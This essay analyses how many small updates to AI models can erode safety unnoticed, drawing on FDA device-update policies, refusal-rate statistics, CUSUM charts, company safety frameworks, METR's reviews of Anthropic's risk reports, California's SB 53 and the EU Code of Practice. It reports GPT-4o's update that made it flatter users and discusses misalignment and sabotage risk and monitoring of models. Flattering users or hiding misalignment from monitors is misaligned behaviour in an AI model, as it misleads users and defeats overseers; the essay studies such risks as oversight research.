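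Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show that the same thing can happen with updates to diagnostic software. They measure the software by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. A new version is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

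Requiring an improvement sounds like a good safeguard, but it doesn't prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. This is what would happen to software that started at 80 per cent on both:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? |
|---|---|---|---|
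| Original | 80% | 80% | |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | yes |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% | yes |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | yes |

Version 2 is already worse than the original on both measures, though neither update broke the rule. A manufacturer could do this without bad intent, for example by making its software cheaper or simpler, or by repeatedly fitting it too closely to the training data.

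### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for approving updates, running each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average final sensitivity in two of the simulations (specificity was almost the same). In the first, the proposed versions gradually got worse. In the second, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds.

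| Policy | Which updates it allows | Steady decline | Early gains, then swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | All | useless | 71.1% |
| Reset | Those acceptable compared with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Those acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Those acceptable compared with every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
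| BABR | As BAC, with a looser limit after clear improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset failed in the simulation of steady decline, where it approved about nine updates and the software lost seven points. Baseline did well there but badly in the other simulation, because the first version of the software was only about 70 per cent sensitive. Once the software had improved, Baseline let it get worse again, and it finished about five points below the software under Reset. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and in the worst stretch of 15 rounds it made an average of more than six bad approvals.

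A device compared only with its previous version can get worse without limit, and a comparison with only the original can become too easy to pass. FDA's recommendation to test against both the original and the last modified version would have helped in both simulations, but a device could still pass both comparisons while losing everything it had gained. If it improves from 70 to 80 per cent and then loses one point per update, it can fall back to 70 with every version close to the one before it and no worse than the original. BAC and BABR guard against this by comparing each proposal with every approved version.

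They also deal with errors that accumulate with repeated testing. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad update 5 per cent of the time. If a manufacturer proposes twelve bad updates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46 per cent. BAC divides a fixed budget for such errors among all the tests in a window. In these simulations, the budget allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds. BABR increases the budget when a version is clearly better than the previous best.

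This caution lowers performance when the updates are good. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the 20 rounds was 79 per cent under Blind, 77 under Reset and 75 under BAC. (The paper's text reports a 4 per cent gap between the final models under BABR and Reset, but its table shows both at about 80 per cent.) Blind also adopted improvements fastest in a simulation where the manufacturer kept retraining on more data. These results are a fair argument for frequent releases if most updates are expected to be good.

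BAC did worse when the order of the versions from best to worst kept changing. Its average sensitivity was then 69 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) takes up this problem, because the usual ways of limiting errors assume that the data keep coming from an unchanging population. That assumption suits chatbots poorly, because their users keep asking new things.

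Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with manufacturers using an automatic policy in between. The simulations use invented software and simple measures, so they show which policies can fail but don't measure how often real devices deteriorate.

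### Twelve small drops in a refusal rate

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of a sample of 1,000 dangerous requests, and each monthly update lowers that by one percentage point. When testers compare two versions on separate samples of $n$ requests, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

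For the first update, $p_1$ is 0.98 and $p_2$ is 0.97, so the standard error is about 0.7 points and the one-point drop is about 1.4 standard errors. Testers usually flag a difference only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so they would not flag this one.

| Update | Refusal rate | Standard errors below the previous version | Standard errors below the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
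| 2 | 96% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 86% | 0.7 | 10.1 |

After a year the model complies with 140 dangerous requests per thousand, seven times as many as at the start. A tester who compared each version with the original would have flagged a problem at the second update. If the tester compared each version only with the previous one, the monthly drop in the refusal rate would be slightly less statistically significant each time, because results become noisier as the rate moves away from 100 per cent.

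The table assumes that every test result exactly matches the true rate. Real results vary, and over the year one or two of the monthly comparisons would probably cross 1.96 by chance. But each would look like one bad month, with a drop of perhaps two or three points. Only a comparison with the original would show the full twelve-point fall.

With about 3,800 requests per version, testers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first one-point drop. They would need about 14,000 for the same chance of detecting a half-point drop. Larger tests can detect smaller drops, but at any test size, a small enough drop will probably go undetected.

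Sending the same requests to both versions can help even more. If the updated model answered ten requests that the original had refused, and nothing else changed, chance would be a poor explanation. But updates often fix some old failures while adding new ones, and the fixes hide part of the decline.

Comparing updates with a fixed version takes almost no extra work, because the developer can reuse the original results as long as the test and scoring method stay the same. If either changes, the developer has to run the new test on the original model, so it should keep a working copy.

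### The CUSUM chart

Some declines are too small to detect even in a comparison with the original. Suppose one update permanently lowers the refusal rate from 98 to 97.2 per cent. Even if testers know the original rate precisely, the drop in a monthly test of 1,000 requests is typically only 1.8 standard errors, so a typical result passes every month if each test is judged separately.

The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds these small deviations together. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in the 1950s for checking quality in factories. If $x_t$ is the refusal rate in month $t$ and $\mu_0$ is the reference rate, the chart tracks

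$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu_0 - x_t - k\right), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The allowance $k$ stops ordinary variation from building up in $S_t$, and testers usually set it to half the smallest shift they want to detect. They raise an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. Here $k$ could be 0.4 points and $h$ could be 2 points, which is about 4.5 standard errors of a single test.

With a constant shortfall of 0.8 points, the total grows by 0.4 a month and reaches the limit in the fifth month. If the rate instead falls by a point every month, the total is 0.6 after the first month and 2.2 after the second, which triggers an alarm. A single unlucky result of 97 per cent adds 0.6, which disappears after two normal months.

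The chart depends heavily on an accurate reference rate. A test of 1,000 requests could easily be wrong by half a percentage point, and the chart would then add that error to its total every month. The developer should test the original version on a much larger sample than it uses for its monthly checks.

### When a dangerous skill improves

Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of 200 hacking tasks, its developer considers 50 per cent dangerous, and each update adds two percentage points. Each gain is only about 0.4 standard errors, so no single update looks important. But after ten updates, the score reaches 50 per cent, more than four standard errors above where it started.

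Feng and colleagues' policies would not prevent this, because they treat a higher score as good. FDA's rule handles it better, since a significant effect in either direction can require a new clearance. A CUSUM chart also detects gains if testers replace $\mu_0 - x_t$ with $x_t - \mu_0$.

A danger line also differs from a refusal rate because a developer can measure each version against it directly, without a reference version. Running the full evaluation on every version would be the safest approach, but also the most expensive. A developer could instead run a cheaper test on every update and repeat the full evaluation when the test score has risen far enough above its level at the last full evaluation. The reference version then matters again, as it does for the re-testing thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and the EU's rule on similar models.

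In the example, a trigger at ten points would lead to a new evaluation after five updates, halfway to the danger line. The rise would then be about two standard errors. Noise could still delay the trigger by a few updates, so setting it much closer to the line would be risky. After the full evaluation, the developer can safely restart the count from the new version, because it has measured how much room is left. If it restarts the count after every smaller test, the trigger may never go off.

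### Where the comparison with medical devices fails

A medical device has a stated use and usually an agreed measure of success. ContaCT, one of Feng and colleagues' examples, checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a specialist. Its manufacturer compared its results with those of neuroradiologists and found a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent. If an update lowered both numbers, few would dispute that it had made the device worse.

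People use a general-purpose chatbot for nearly everything. Version GG of GPT-4o was better than its predecessors at maths and science but too flattering, and no accepted formula combines those changes into one score. A change control plan for such a model would also be hard to write. FDA wants specific changes that a manufacturer can verify, and "more intuitive" is too vague to qualify. The requirement to stay within the intended use would exclude very little if that use is to help with whatever people ask.

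Even the refusal example makes the problem look easier than it is. Someone has to decide which 1,000 requests count as dangerous, and people who want help with a crime will keep rewording their requests until one works, whereas a blocked artery doesn't change in response to the software that looks for it.

Medicine has some of the same difficulties. GRAIL was developing a blood test to detect cancer early, and its researchers may wait up to 30 months for a diagnosis that shows whether a result was right. Doctors may also differ on what counts as a diagnosis. Once the test is in use, its results will affect what doctors do, which makes later accuracy harder to measure.

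The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, it asked how it should assess the risks of these devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports the paper's idea of classifying devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong answer would be, but wants the FDA to refine it (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

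AI developers could still apply FDA's comparison rule to a few narrow, measurable properties, such as refusals, hacking skill and flattery. They would name the properties in advance, keep the last fully tested version as a reference, and repeat the full evaluation whenever any property had moved too far from that reference in either direction. But this would catch only faults that someone had thought to measure. Before April 2025, for example, a list based on OpenAI's launch tests would not have included flattery.

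## Company safety frameworks: when an updated model must be tested again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used to have a numerical rule for when a changed model needed new tests for dangerous capabilities. All three now judge whether the change is significant instead, and only Anthropic appears to have kept a calendar deadline. These rules are in the companies' safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company looks for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the precautions it will take if it finds them. The companies wrote the frameworks voluntarily, though California and the European Union now impose related legal duties.

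### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an essay criticising a later revision, quotes the original commitment to test models "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but let six months of post-training improvements accumulate instead of three. Staff would routinely make a preliminary assessment of whether a model had reached either limit since its last comprehensive assessment. If it had, they would carry out a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic kept both limits until February 2026.

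The count ran from the last comprehensive assessment, so a small update in between did not restart it. The FDA's rule for medical devices guards against bio-creep in much the same way.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training method. If $C$ is the computation and $A$ is the efficiency relative to some fixed older method, effective compute is

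$$E = C \times A.$$

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which both computation and efficiency triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81. A company can estimate $A$ by working out how much computation the older method would have needed to reach the same performance.

This measure suits a large new training run but not an update. Post-training usually takes far less computation than the initial run, yet it can improve a model a great deal, as it did with DeepSeek's R1 in May 2025. A company could in principle convert such gains into an equivalent amount of computation, but Anthropic had no precise way to do this, so version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* counted post-training in calendar time. Changes to a model's tools or thinking time may need no training, so a rule based on training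 compute does not cover them.

A calendar rule requires new tests after a set time, so it catches accumulated small changes even if nobody notices them or agrees that they matter. But elapsed time is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. The large upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet came four months after the original release. If the period had started with that release, the old three-month rule would already have required new tests. The six-month rule would not have, though Anthropic tested the upgrade anyway.

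### Anthropic's rule since February 2026

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, dropped both limits on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, has two main provisions that affect updates.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly released models, including the results of capability and alignment evaluations for each. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. (A similar rule covers models that only its own staff use. Anthropic then has 30 days after deciding that a model poses significantly greater risks.)

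The policy therefore still accounts for accumulated changes, but less firmly than before. The regular report covers whatever is in service, so it will eventually include a model that has changed in twelve small steps. The rule for separate analyses also compares a release with models already analysed, not just with the previous version. But the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". It does not define when an updated model counts as a new one, or how recent the evaluation results in a report must be. It also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together.

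A smaller model could improve a lot without triggering a separate analysis, as long as it remained less capable than the best model already analysed. This makes some sense for misuse, because the stronger model's abilities are already available, but less if the smaller model has weaker safeguards.

Updates can also take months to appear in the regular reports. Each report describes Anthropic's models as they were on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If one report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, the next could come out at the end of July, so the public might wait nearly seven months to read about an update made on 2 January. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July and left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released soon afterwards.

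Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave older models little space. Its part on misalignment runs from page 17 to past page 80 and concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" takes up about a page. This focus is a reasonable way to look for the greatest danger, but it leaves little room to describe how an older product has changed since its release.

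Version 3.4 does better on changes to safeguards, which a compute rule would miss. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. For example, if Anthropic relaxed a filter on Claude Fable 5 in a noteworthy way, a later report should include the change even though the model's weights had stayed the same.

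### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, had a stricter compute rule than Anthropic's. OpenAI would run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no calendar interval for testing.

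The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets no compute multiple that triggers new testing. It applies to a new or updated product that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. It covers incremental updates if they raise capability by an unexpectedly large amount. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as a new feature, if the change means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

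The provision on features is useful because it covers more than changes to the weights. The provision on incremental updates is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI can discover an unexpectedly large gain only if it already runs some tests on every update. A gain spread over twelve small, expected updates might never qualify, although the broader criterion of whether a product could reach a dangerous level would still apply.

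OpenAI's framework divides such tests into automated evaluations, which staff can repeat often, and expert "deep dives", which check whether the automated results are reliable. In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and what it discloses.

Google DeepMind started with the same two kinds of limit as Anthropic. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the framework's first version on 17 May 2024. In it, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. This was a weaker promise than Anthropic's because it was only an aim.

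Google DeepMind later dropped the numbers. It revised the framework again in September 2025, and under this version it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, then assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter summary. The company begins a proportionate assessment when a model reaches one of these levels, before it reaches the more dangerous Critical Capability Level. Like the danger line in the previous section, a fixed level can be checked without comparing the model to an earlier version, but someone still has to measure the model often enough to notice when it reaches that level.

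| Framework | What leads to a new assessment | Compared with | Who decides | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, regular reports | Three to six months since the last report | No single version; covers all public models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A Risk Report, with some redactions |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, between reports | Release of a significantly more capable model | All models with published risk analyses | Anthropic | An analysis of that model |
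| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level that current safeguards don't address | Fixed capability levels and existing safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Results for major releases |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Earlier versions of the model | Internal governance bodies | Safety reports on major models |

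All these rules concern severe harms, so none would have required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for flattery in April 2025. OpenAI later promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but that promise was separate from its framework. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to covering flattery, because it added a danger level for harmful manipulation. But that level concerns people who misuse a model to change others' beliefs on a large scale, whereas GPT-4o mostly agreed with beliefs that users already had.

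### Twelve small updates in one year

Suppose a company fully tests a model on 1 January and then releases an update on the last day of every month. Each update adds training equal to 2 per cent of the original training compute, and the efficiency of training does not change. At the end of the year, effective compute has grown to

$$\frac{E_{12}}{E_0} = 1 + 12 \times 0.02 = 1.24$$

times its original level. The table shows what each rule would require if no single update looked significant by itself.

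| Rule | Compute limit | Calendar limit | New assessments during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times; not reached | 3 months | End of March, June, September and December |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times; not reached | 6 months | End of June and December |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | none | Report every 3 to 6 months | Two to four reports; no separate analysis |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times; not reached | none | None under the compute rule |
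| OpenAI, version 2 | none | none | None, unless OpenAI judges that the model could reach a dangerous level |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times; not reached | 3 months | End of March, June, September and December |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | none | none | None, unless the company judges the gain material |

At this rate, the model would pass OpenAI's old compute limit with the 51st update, more than four years after the original test. It would reach Anthropic's fourfold limit after twelve and a half years and Google DeepMind's sixfold limit after almost 21. Companies replace models much sooner than that, so in practice these limits would never apply to updates of this size.

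The result changes if performance gains count as well as computation. If each update improved the model as much as 12 per cent more effective compute would, the gains would multiply to about 3.9 times after twelve updates ($1.12^{12}$). A thirteenth would take the model past a fourfold increase in effective compute, although the company would still have used only 26 per cent more computation. Whether post-training triggers a new test under a compute rule therefore depends almost entirely on how the company converts better performance into compute, which outsiders can't check.

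Under version 3.4, Anthropic might publish its mid-year report on 30 June with a coverage date of 31 May. The report would then cover five of the six updates released by 30 June. A company following the spirit of the policy would rerun its main tests on the May version, but reusing the January results with a short explanation might also comply.

A calendar rule also needs a margin for growth between tests. The previous section described a model whose score on hacking tasks rises by two percentage points with each update, from 30 per cent towards a danger line at 50. If the company tests every $T$ months, the score rises by $r$ points a month and the danger line is $d$, it should raise an alarm at

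$$a = d - rT.$$

With quarterly tests the alarm belongs at 44 per cent, and with tests every six months at 38. If the company waited for a score of 50 and tested quarterly, the model would cross the line in October and nobody would know until the end of December. (Real progress is uneven, so a sensible company would leave more room than this.)

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin. Its evaluations were meant to raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from danger, which is more than the fourfold gap between tests. In October 2024 the company admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and said that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates. The admission was honest, but it is an awkward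 reason for testing less often, because a company that can't predict how far a model will improve between tests usually has reason to shorten the interval.

### Slow tests and private judgements

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval made teams run frequent evaluations when they could have been testing more comprehensively or improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that one round finished three days late and that it believed the delay had produced better results.

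The difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. An evaluator who uses a poor prompt or allows only one attempt may conclude that a model can't do something that a determined user could get it to do. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An Anthropic employee, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, acknowledged significant under-elicitation but thought the models were too far from the danger thresholds for it to matter. Four hurried tests a year with poor elicitation could easily be worse than two good ones.

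The essay objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and called for a promise to do the full assessment at least every six months. The employee replied that they didn't understand the objection. The difference seems small if the checks are frequent. With monthly checks, the assessment starts at most a month late. The later change from a number to "significantly more capable" matters much more, because nobody can say afterwards that Anthropic missed the date.

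Flexible rules have an advantage over a fixed multiple or date, which can require an expensive evaluation of a model that has barely changed and then fail to require one after a large change the following week. A competent team that looks at the evidence should be able to make better decisions about when to test.

But the team that judges whether a change is significant works for the company that wants to release the update. Finding a change significant means delay and extra work, and there is usually no public record when the team decides otherwise. The judgement is also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it could not easily rule out that its best model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It sensibly promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model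 clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This gave it a fixed model to compare against, though "clearly" again left some room for judgement.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The company published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the fourth changed the rule on analyses between reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also argues that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. This is a serious argument against pausing alone but a much weaker one against testing, which burdens a company far less.

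Anthropic has some checks on its own judgement. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, at least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Reports, and a third party reviews the company's compliance about once a year. This review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it was right to judge a particular change insignificant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

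Full evaluations are expensive, which is a reason to do them less often but not to remove the deadline. A company could run cheap tests on every update, with certain results triggering an early full evaluation, and still do a full evaluation at least every six months. Staff could order extra tests at their discretion, but not postpone the ones that are due. Anthropic's 2024 policy was already close to this.

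### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are some of the best evidence on what outsiders can learn about a developer whose models keep changing.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

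The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

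So the review could establish whether Anthropic's argument was convincing for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but not much about later versions. METR published 97 days later, enough time for three of the monthly updates in the example above. Reviewers who worked from a document alone also could not discover a change that its writers had missed.

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Updates tend to increase capabilities, so a conclusion based on limited capabilities needs renewing more often than one based on strong safeguards. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

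Anthropic also argues in the report that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This is reasonable evidence if the company examined the earlier models well and the new ones are similar. But a long line of apparently safe versions is less reassuring if the methods could have missed a problem in the earlier models, as METR feared.

Anthropic has tried to write risk reports that remain valid when its models change. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was also meant to apply to future models within a specified scope. This approach resembles the change control plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, except that no regulator approved the scope. A February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. In METR's *Review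 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers thought this report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Even a well-supported report depends on someone measuring each updated model to confirm that it is still within the scope.

Better access has since made outside review more informative. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The October review did not benefit, because METR had agreed to it under the earlier terms. A team inside the company could in principle examine an update before its release, or at least within days of it.

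The first results came on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This fairly strongly supports the objection to private judgements, because Anthropic normally decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, so at least part of its work described the company as it was a few weeks earlier.

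This access came with limits on what METR could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for readers to rely on the conclusions without seeing the evidence.

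## California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but California and the European Union have laws that apply when a released model changes. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a "substantially modified" model, though the largest developers write their own criteria for what counts as substantial. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. Companies that sign it agree to reassess a model before releasing a change that undermines their case that the model is safe, and to update their reports on their most capable models every six months if those models have changed. Neither SB 53 nor the Code would clearly have required a report on the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

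### California's rule on modified models

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

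Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer publishes the report on its own website and doesn't need a state agency's approval first.

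The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its separate Preparedness Framework. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The developer can loosen its definition later, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they need no framework and the penalty does not apply to them.

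SB 53 also does not specify which earlier version a developer should compare a new one with. A company that compared each version only with the previous one, as in the earlier example of the falling refusal rate, might never publish a report.

The count of computing operations accumulates across updates because it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model with $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just under the threshold, and each update adds 2 per cent of that amount. The sixth update brings the total to about $1.01 \times 10^{26}$, which makes the model a frontier model. The developer would then presumably owe a report, even if the sixth update was trivial.

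The required risk assessments cover only extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A report could therefore meet every requirement without mentioning flattery or bias.

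In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The model was a new release with its own name, so the dispute does little to clarify what counts as a substantial modification. There seems to be no official guidance on the phrase. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to define a substantial modification.

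### Should the law define "substantial"?

Any precise definition would probably have been a bad one. A compute threshold would have the same gaps as the companies' old compute rules. A threshold based on benchmark scores would need frequent revision as models improved. Requiring a report on every update would produce many reports on minor changes, such as how often a model uses emoji or bullet points. Developers know their models best, and when they publish their own definitions, outsiders can compare them and lawmakers can later adopt the best one.

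When Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor to SB 53, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to a California Assembly analysis. The same analysis describes SB 53 as a light-touch approach based on transparency. A later Assembly analysis records amendments that narrowed several definitions and simplified the disclosures. Anthropic has also argued for flexible, lightweight standards that can change as best practices emerge, though it wants developers to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model.

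However, each company writes its own definition and benefits from making it narrow. A careful developer with a broad definition has to publish more reports than a careless competitor with a narrow one. The attorney general would also struggle to prove that a company had broken its own vague rule.

I think the case for flexibility justifies leaving "substantial" undefined in a first law, but not leaving open which earlier version an update should be compared with. Lawmakers could have required developers to compare each update with the version in their last full report, as the FDA does with medical devices, without setting a technical threshold that might go out of date. They could also have required a short public log of updates that developers judged too small to report.

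### An update under EU law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most advanced models that could have a large effect across the Union. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack.

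The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything that a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, so the developer's own updates do not create a new one. The duty to assess risk lasts for the model's whole life, whether or not the developer gives a retrained version a new name. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

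The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that do not sign must show this by other means, and the Commission expects to ask them more questions, including about how they have modified their models.

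Before putting a model on the market, a signatory completes a full assessment and writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The code then provides for changes in several ways:

- The company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it sets in advance. It can base these on time, training compute, thinking time, tools or the number of people with access. Poor results can lead to a full assessment.
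- It monitors the model in use, for example through user feedback and public forums. It also gives enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- It updates the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its justification. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power for answering questions.
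- For its most capable models, it provides an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similar to a safe one.

More thinking time can therefore require a new report, even if the weights stay the same. The six-month rule also covers gradual change, because the comparison is with the model in the last report and the change does not have to be "material". In the earlier example of twelve small monthly updates, a signatory would have to produce about two updated reports a year on a top model. Each report requires a full assessment, although the company can reuse parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate.

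The six-month rule does not cover a company's less capable models, however many people use them. A cheap default chatbot that changes every month could therefore go much longer without an updated report, unless one of the changes was material.

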